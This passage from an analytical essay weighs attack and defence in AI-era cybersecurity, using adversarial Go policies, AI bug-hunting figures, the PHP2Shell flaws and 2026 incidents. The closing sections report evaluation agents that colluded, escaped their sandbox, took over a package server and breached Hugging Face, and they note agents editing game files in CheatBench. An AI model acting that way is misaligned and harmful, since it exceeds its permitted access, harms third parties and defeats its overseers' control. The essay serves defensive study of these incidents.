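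A given head start can also lose its value over time. In March 2024, Leela lost 7–3 at knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara in rapid and blitz games. Its developers then trained a network for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. The opponents and time controls differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But an attacker can evidently train to overcome a disadvantage, and a defender who measured the necessary margin in 2024 would have found it too small within a year.

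The main limit of these experiments is that the players can't change the rules. Leela can't restore its missing rook or invent a new piece, but an AI agent with access to the computer running the game might be able to. *CheatBench* (2026) tests for this by asking agents to win chess and Go games from favorable positions against very strong programs, while leaving the game's files open to editing, which lets an agent alter the play. In a real conflict, an attacker would first look for similar ways to change the rules, and a defender who considered only its starting resources would overestimate its advantage.

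### Beating a superhuman Go program

Chess games played at odds show that a weaker player can hold out with a good enough start, and experiments with the board game Go show that one can also win from an even start by finding something the stronger player misjudges. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human.

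In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internals.

The first of these adversaries tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

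The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a different flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

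The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it by hand to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. In chess, a head start makes up for a gap in skill, but here the stronger player had an enormous head start and still lost because of one blind spot.

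Other Go programs share the weakness. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalls testing several of them when people first noticed it in about 2020 or 2021. So people knew of the weakness at least a year before anyone trained a program to exploit it.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports a similar result in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. Programs trained by the same general method as KataGo played strongly but made decisive mistakes early on, when they had to preserve an advantage over many moves. Results from two small games may not hold for larger ones, but they show that a program can win often while making errors that an ordinary opponent never exploits.

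### Attempts to repair KataGo

After learning of the attack, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was more of the same training on hand-picked positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New adversaries beat all three defenses (see table).

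| Defense | New attack | Positions the defender examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Sacrifice trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
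| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. A defender that searches 512 positions per move is superhuman, except for the vision transformer, which needs about 32,768 to match the best humans.

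The defenses did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games against a quick defender won almost none against one that looked further ahead. Stopping any particular attack also took little computing power. In the nine-round race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, a cost-exchange ratio strongly in the defense's favor. But that ratio applies only to attacks the defender has seen. Training the last attacker in the race took 26% of the computing power that had gone into the final defender, and training the new one took less than 5%.

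Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the flaw keeps coming back because rings can differ in size, in what lies inside them, in how many free points surround each group, and in several other ways, which makes the number of combinations huge. Rings rarely come up when the program plays itself, so it gets too few examples to learn a general rule. Each adversary finds one or two weak spots and gains nothing by finding others. Human beginners learn to defend against the whole family after a short explanation, but KataGo learns from examples and fixes one weakness at a time. Nobody has yet managed to fix the whole family at once, which is the kind of repair that would help a weaker defender most.

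Great skill therefore doesn't remove exploitable flaws, and repairing the known ones left others, even in a game with simple rules and a narrow attack surface. Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that the offense-defense balance favors attackers. That seems right when the defender stays fixed while the attacker practices against a copy of it. In their experiments, the attacker could lose any number of games in private, limited only by computing time. An intruder on a live network might get only one failed attempt before the defender changes its security. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defenders that adapt during an attack.

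In Go, the weaker player attacks and the superhuman one defends, which is also the reverse of the hard case in this debate. If humans hand their defense to a superhuman AI, it may have blind spots that even a mediocre attacker can find. But a superhuman attacker may also have blind spots that defenders could exploit. Developers could search for them in copies of their own models, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, provided that the model behaves the same way in a test as in an attack.

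### A simulated network with nobody defending it

Computer networks have far looser rules than board games. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to gain full control. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally able. The runs do show that an AI agent can carry out a long intrusion from beginning to end. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate would require completing each one correctly more than 98% of the time.

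No security staff defended the network, and the intruder faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. Detection matters a great deal in an attack with so many steps. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and threw the intruder out immediately when they did. The intruder would stay hidden for all 32 steps about 19% of the time, and an agent that otherwise succeeds in 60% of attempts would succeed in about 12%. That is again low enough to deter an attacker with a 21% threshold, if it gets only one attempt. With no alarms and no limit on attempts, even the April version would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

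The calculation favors the defenders in one respect, since a more capable attacker might avoid detection or find a shorter route. But the designers of a simulated network make sure that a complete route exists, and a well-maintained real network may not have one. Running the simulation more times cannot show how often well-maintained networks lack one.

### AI on both sides

In attack/defense contests, a long-established type of hacking competition, each team protects its own vulnerable machine while trying to break into its opponent's. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone et al., 2025) reports on 23 of these contests played by AI agents. Defense looks much easier on its figures, with defending agents patching a flaw in 54.3% of cases and attacking agents gaining a first foothold in only 28.3%.

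The advantage depends on what counts as success. A patch is of little use if it shuts down the service it was meant to protect, and agents patched the flaw while keeping the service running in only 23.9% of cases. In 15.2%, they also kept every intruder out. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. The attackers' rate matters most for deterrence, because a failed attack counts the same whether it was caused by a clever repair or the attacker's own incompetence. A 28.3% chance of getting in is above the 21% threshold, although a first foothold is much less than control of a network.

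The contests compared attack with defense, not strong agents with weak ones. They also used machines with flaws planted to be found, and had no equivalent of flaws that only the more capable side can see.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, tested defense on a larger scale and without any attackers. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws on their own in widely used open-source software, including flaws the organizers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152.

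At that price, a defender can afford to search a lot of code. The organizers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could count the ones that every system missed, which is rarely possible with real software. But almost a third of the planted flaws were still open at the end, and an attacker may need only one. The final also didn't measure how well the systems handle flaws too subtle for the organizers to think of planting.

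None of these network experiments includes, or could include, an attacker smarter than today's models, but they could still vary the gap between the sides, as odds chess does. Organizers could set attacking agents running the newest model against defenders running a model a year or two older, on the same machines, and give the defenders an extra hour or week to make repairs before the attack begins. Repeating this with each new generation of models would measure how large a head start makes up for a given gap in ability, and whether the required head start keeps growing.

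## Field evidence from AI-assisted bug hunting in software

In 2026, AI models began finding large numbers of serious flaws in software that experts had examined for years. Anthropic gave its strongest bug-finding model, Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders at first. The year therefore became a natural test of whether defenders can exhaust the supply of flaws, as the theory of finite attack surfaces suggests. Many defenders had better search tools than most of their likely attackers, so this was an easier test than facing an attacker that searches better than they do would be.

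### What running out of flaws would look like

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how hard people look. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that the current model can recognize, and each monthly scan finds half of those that remain. If developers fix everything found, the monthly totals will be 500, 250, 125 and about 63. If a new model then recognizes 600 flaws that the old one couldn't, the next total jumps to about 330 before falling again. A decline between model releases shows only that the current model has fewer flaws left that it can recognize. Better evidence that the program is running out of flaws would be a lower peak with each new model, on the same code and with similar effort.

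Daniel Stenberg created curl, a data-transfer program that Apple and many others build into their products. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes a second sign. If tools can find nearly every flaw, developers should soon find only recently introduced ones, so the age of newly reported flaws should drop toward zero. The rate of bug fixes should also fall.

Overlap between searches is a third sign. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 25 are the same, the program probably contains about 400 (100 × 100 / 25). If 80 are the same, it probably contains about 125. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as searches by two AI models probably do.

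### Firefox and the claim that defects are finite

Firefox provides the clearest comparison between two generations of AI bug hunting. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first evaluation.

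Most of those 271 flaws were presumably already in Firefox when Opus 4.6 searched it. An attacker with Mythos Preview at that time could have found hundreds of flaws that a defender with Opus 4.6 had missed. Some of the increase may come from a longer or broader search, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a better model, but they suggest that a defender one model behind can miss far more than a few flaws.

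Mozilla takes the results as good news. Attackers used to benefit because experts could find flaws that automated tools missed. An attacker could spend months of expert work on one flaw, while defenders couldn't put that much effort into every part of the browser. Mozilla says Mythos Preview is as capable as the world's best researchers, which lets defenders find such flaws with little effort. It adds that the model found no flaw that an elite human couldn't have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

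The comparison with elite humans is weaker evidence than it looks, because a searcher about as good as the best humans should find roughly what they could find and miss any flaws that neither could find. Mozilla's argument from Firefox's design is stronger. Developers built the browser in modules so that people could reason about whether each part is correct, and Mozilla doubts that such code hides flaws nobody can comprehend. In a footnote, Mozilla cautions that as AI does more of the programming, code may outgrow human understanding, and flaws may become more complex at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software.

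Josh Aas, a co-founder of the Let's Encrypt certificate authority, guesses that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year (Aas, 2026). That would make attacks much harder, but it might not deter them. If a program had 1,000 flaws, 50 would remain. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of finding each would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. To bring that chance below a 21% attack threshold, developers would have to leave no more than 23 flaws. Aas also expects most projects to fall well short of 95% because they lack the money, time or motivation.

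### Project Glasswing's backlog

Mozilla told other teams to expect to put most other work aside while they fixed bugs. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and use, have only a few volunteers to fix them. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let about 50 partners search their own code for flaws with Mythos Preview. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

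According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and severe. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe bugs to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

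Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the data suspicious and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check the data.

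Timing only partly explains the low patch count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the May figures for all severities. The table compares them with the latest figures from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
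| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share has doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch has tripled. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, 967 of the May reports would still have no known patch more than five months later, well beyond the usual 90 days. Some reports don't need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those describe flaws that aren't real.

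VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and exploits, is the most persistent critic of these figures. Its researcher Patrick Garrity checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found 202 entries marked as fixed in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

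VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that companies need help deciding which flaws matter, but its complaint about severity is sound and fits the reviewers' results in May. Some of its other comparisons are less fair. Garrity gets 0.8% by dividing the number of fixes by all candidates, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or hypothesis that nobody has checked yet. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questions how the share of valid findings could rise to 94.2% while duplicates multiplied. Both can happen because Anthropic counts a real flaw as valid even if someone else has already reported it.

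In November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed entries in the ledger. That count is almost certainly too low, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the main public catalog of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. By either count, maintainers are repairing flaws much more slowly than AI is finding them.

The partners may be doing better, since they can fix their own code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and outsiders can't check it. It also counts flaws found, but the number still unfixed would better measure what an attacker could use.

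### Looking for a falling curve

Stenberg's own project, curl, is a good place to look for depletion because its developers are careful and record how long each vulnerability existed before anyone found it. In April, Stenberg saw no fall yet in either the age of vulnerabilities or the rate of fixes, though he warned that a single project is weak evidence. In his weekly newsletter of 11 April, he wrote that security reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

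Mythos Preview then scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and reported five vulnerabilities. Stenberg accepted one, which he rated low-severity according to AISLE, a company whose own AI tool curl uses. Other searchers kept finding flaws, so the scan's low count did not show that curl had few left. By 12 June, Stenberg had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the 14 October release would fix another 22, including one rated high-severity, the first since 2023.

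The release before that fixed only nine vulnerabilities, but curl's maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July, which probably pushed some into the October total. Even so, the overall record is a reason not to rely on one good scan. Unless most of the later flaws were in new code, the strongest model available in May missed many that other people and tools found within months.

Anthropic scanned curl again in the autumn with its OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his team confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. A scan of well-searched code should find many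 small bugs and few security flaws, as this one did, but it will take several more scans to tell whether curl has reached that point.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, is much larger than curl. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described his students' search for flaws in it. According to WeLiveSecurity (2026), a blog run by the security company ESET, the students first found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. They found about 600 after organizing the search into better workflows, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

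This is encouraging for a weaker defender, because older models with a better method found more flaws than the newest one reportedly had. But it is also evidence against depletion, because each improvement in method revealed hundreds more flaws, faster than the team could write reports and propose fixes. The overlap between the students' 1,000 flaws and Mythos's 479 would be more informative than the totals. If the 1,000 included nearly all 479, the kernel might have few flaws left that models of this kind can find. If they included only 100, the same calculation as before would put the total near 4,800.

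Glasswing provides a rough measure of overlap between searchers' findings. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and about 1,670 in November, more than a fifth of all entries. The increase could mean that different searchers are now finding many of the same flaws, as they would if the supply of undiscovered flaws were running low. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect the timing of updates. Overlap is also bad for defenders if repairs are slow, because when several well-meaning teams find the same flaw within a few months, attackers with similar tools can probably find it too.

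Commercial software shows no decline either. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly update in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, though the June and July totals may include more third-party products. Its author hopes that the counts are nearing a peak, after which developers will have cleared the backlog in old code and will catch new flaws before release. That is possible, and one would expect a sharp rise at the start of such a process. A lower peak in discoveries with a stronger searcher would indicate depletion, but Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel have not shown one so far.

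Some projects may already be close. Aas mentions a few that chose their technology so well and tested their code so thoroughly that AI models find few flaws in them. He calls these projects rare, and recommends safer programming languages because they rule out whole classes of flaws.

### What layers did

Firefox runs each website in a separate sandbox, which limits what the site's code can do to the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore usually has to combine a flaw in the part that displays pages with another in the sandbox. This means Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities were not 271 complete attacks. Fixing flaws in either part leaves attackers fewer working combinations.

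According to one account, Mythos Preview also found flaws in the Linux kernel but couldn't exploit them because of the kernel's defense in depth. Anthropic's list of published findings doesn't support this as a general claim. It includes two kernel flaws that Anthropic says allow local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run an ordinary program on a machine gains much greater control over it. The kernel's defenses may still have stopped attacks from outside, which are harder because the attacker starts without any access. Anthropic also lists a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that would let an outsider run code without logging in.

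Several layers of defense can also still fail at once from a common cause. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates devices use to check that a website is genuine. A fake bank site would look legitimate to the customer, however strong the encryption. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

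Other measures protect a network even while its software has unfixed flaws. Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed records of activity. Defenders don't have to find the flaws first, so these steps are especially useful against an attacker that is better at finding them. But extra login requirements may not stop an attacker that exploits a flaw in the login system, because it may never have to log in.

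### The race after a patch

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that AI bug hunting favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many defenders can't do this. According to two industry reports cited by The Costa Rica News (2026), the typical time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and about seven in 2025. Over a shorter period, the median time organizations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. An organization that took 43 days would leave a flaw open for about five weeks after attackers typically began to use it. The seven-day figure covers only flaws that attackers chose to exploit, which are the ones that matter most.

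Attackers can also work backward from a patch to an exploit for the flaw it fixes. Aas warns that AI makes this fast even for closed-source software, and advises developers to look for variations of a flaw before they release the first fix. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has discovered an AI framework designed for this kind of attack. Defenders who fix more flaws therefore also give attackers more clues, which puts users who are slow to install the patches at risk.

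Attackers also use AI to find new flaws. In May, Google said it had found a zero-day exploit that a well-known criminal group had developed with AI. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that the group planned to use it widely and that Google warned the vendor first. Google says only that its discovery may have prevented the attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there are probably many more such exploits that nobody has traced to AI.

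Even so, attackers have used very few of the newly found flaws. An editorial in the Times Leader cites a Google report that monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while attackers exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. VulnCheck found a similar rate for flaws credited to Anthropic, with two of 442 exploited. In September, Google also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine (summarized in Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

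The low rate does not show that denial is working. Criminals need only a few good exploits at a time, so they would leave most flaws alone even if every one were easy to use. If 0.2% of the 93,450 CVEs that VulnCheck counted in 2026 were exploited, attackers would still have used nearly 190. The rate also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and recently published flaws have had less time to attract attackers. An AI attacker would choose flaws for their usefulness, so defenders can learn little from the average flaw about the ones it would pick.

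Verification is becoming cheap. According to the same editorial, a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel. At that price, checking all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate flaws would cost about $137,000. Someone would still have to write and test the repairs and persuade users to install them. The editorial also cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using.

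### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, provided the most serious test of the year. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the underlying mistake. If PHP ran out of memory while building a data structure, it jumped to its cleanup routine, which treated the half-built data as complete. An attacker who had already placed the right content in memory could use that error to take control.

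The fix reached the public only after attacks had apparently begun.

- In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found the flaws, working with OpenAI.
- On 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026).
- On 20 October, someone leaked details on an internet forum.
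- On 21 October, PHP's developers released the fixes. The internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day.
- By 26 October, a researcher's decoy servers had captured the first confirmed success, as Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports.

The claim that an attack came four days before the fix rests on Amazon's observation. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, and it's unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on a real website. The PHP Foundation's post-mortem, as Tom's Hardware reports it, confirms that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years. They didn't consider it urgent, and they couldn't settle on a repair that would keep other people's extensions working. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time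 contractors.

PHP's developers had therefore already found the flaw and had missed only what an attacker could do with it. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers describe the chain of steps as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and say that AI made it much easier. This is only just consistent with Mozilla's claim that AI has found nothing an elite human couldn't have found. It also makes the remaining flaws harder to count. Stenberg's team classed 36 of Anthropic's 45 reports as ordinary bugs and was probably right about nearly all of them, but a more capable attacker might combine a few into an attack.

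PHP's other defenses delayed attackers. An attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, and servers place data at random memory addresses to make such attacks harder. Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over* (2026) quotes researchers who thought reliable attacks might be harder than people had expected. Amid millions of attempts, the first confirmed success came to light five days after the fix, which was enough time for an alert administrator to install it. In that case, the attackers first extracted a copy of the server's memory and then used it to run a command.

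Broad measures also helped. Cloudflare filtered known forms of the attack for all its customers, including those who hadn't updated PHP. According to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026), several European government, health and education websites shut down until they could install the fix. Shutting down stopped the attack but also made the sites unavailable to their users. PHP's developers had also suggested turning off the feature that tracks file upload progress. Two days later they announced another, unpatched flaw, and anyone who had followed that advice was already safe from it.

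But many servers will stay exposed. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) cites a scan showing that more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable two days after the fix. PHP 7.3 and older versions get no fix at all, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026). A bank that updates within hours is fairly well protected from the people who attack these servers. But an AI system that only needs somewhere to run copies of itself, or computers from which to attack others, can ignore the bank and use unmaintained servers.

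## Incidents in which AI agents attacked live systems

The simulated company network had no defenders, and attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI found in real software. In 2026, though, AI agents broke into working systems whose owners had alarms and security staff, and nobody had asked the agents to do so. In three of the four cases here, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and attacked systems outside it.

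### From a sandbox to Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives each agent a target program and a particular flaw to exploit. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let the three investigators, who came from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, inspect its records. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

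According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had also escaped in an earlier run, when they took over the package server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. The agents kept control for another week, until they overloaded the server and crashed it. OpenAI's staff then took it offline, closed the route the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July because closing one route had left others open, as with the repairs to KataGo.

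Early on 11 July, the agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later.

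OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating a different alarm, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realized its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

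The delay also matters for deterrence by punishment, because a victim can't retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. Schneier (2026) suggests in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A government that retaliated on a guess during those five days could have punished the wrong party.

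### How long detection took

Less is known about the other three cases. In June, an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. This came to light in August, and the Australian government heard of it in September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer refused malicious code from an agent.

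The intervals in the table start from different events, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Incident | Interval | What ended it or brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| First takeover of OpenAI's package server | 1 day to an alarm, 9 days to shutdown | Staff took the server offline after a crash |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 58 hours from the first leak of data to the agents' last action | Hugging Face's staff cut network access |
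| OpenAI's second escape | 11½ days from regained internet access to the alarm that led to a shutdown | OpenAI's staff stopped the tests |
| Australian Medicare portal | 1 to 3 months to discovery | Discovery after the event |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Up to 4 months to disclosure | Disclosure after the event |
| Malicious code in the UK institute's tests | Refused on review | The project's maintainer |

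Much of the detection was automated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from noise. But the company's later technical timeline, summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), acknowledges that several layers of security had produced signals during the attack and nobody had connected them. The main break-in happened on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack did not reach anyone that quickly.

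People stopped the attacks, although technical barriers blocked individual moves. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and Hugging Face's permissions kept another from seeing more of a server group. But the first agent found a way around the controls, and other agents got the access that the second had been refused. The maintainer was more effective than any of these barriers but had the advantage of judging one piece of code before it could run. By contrast, Anthropic's model had published its package on a public index that doesn't require a reviewer's approval.

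A correct alarm may also leave an attacker time to finish. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of an underlying machine. An intruder this fast therefore faces a much milder form of the intruder's dilemma.

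OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. It also says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the system knowing what to look for. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because the alarm of 27 June reached people two weeks before the breach and they let the run continue.

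### Whether large attacks give themselves away

These cases give mixed support to Bejtlich's argument that larger incidents attract more attention. A more ordinary alarm failed to stop the agents' first takeover of the package server, which ended because they used the server so heavily that it crashed. The Medicare access, which involved a single portal, took far longer to come to light than the attack on Hugging Face.

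At Hugging Face, though, the attack's size also helped hide it. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July. If each action that day had carried an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of prompting a response, the agents would have had only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of getting through the day without one, yet they did. Some of the actions took place on other companies' machines, where Hugging Face couldn't see them. The chances were also far from independent, because staff who have learned to ignore one weak signal will ignore others like it. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts produced the noise that hid the successful path.

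SANS, a security training organization, makes a similar point about the early probes, each of which was too minor to be escalated. It recommends planting fake credentials and fake servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so even one use is a clear warning, and agents have trouble telling them from real ones. This defense gets stronger as an attacker tries more things, as Bejtlich's argument requires. A more capable attacker might learn to recognize the fakes, but it would then have to spend time checking everything it found.

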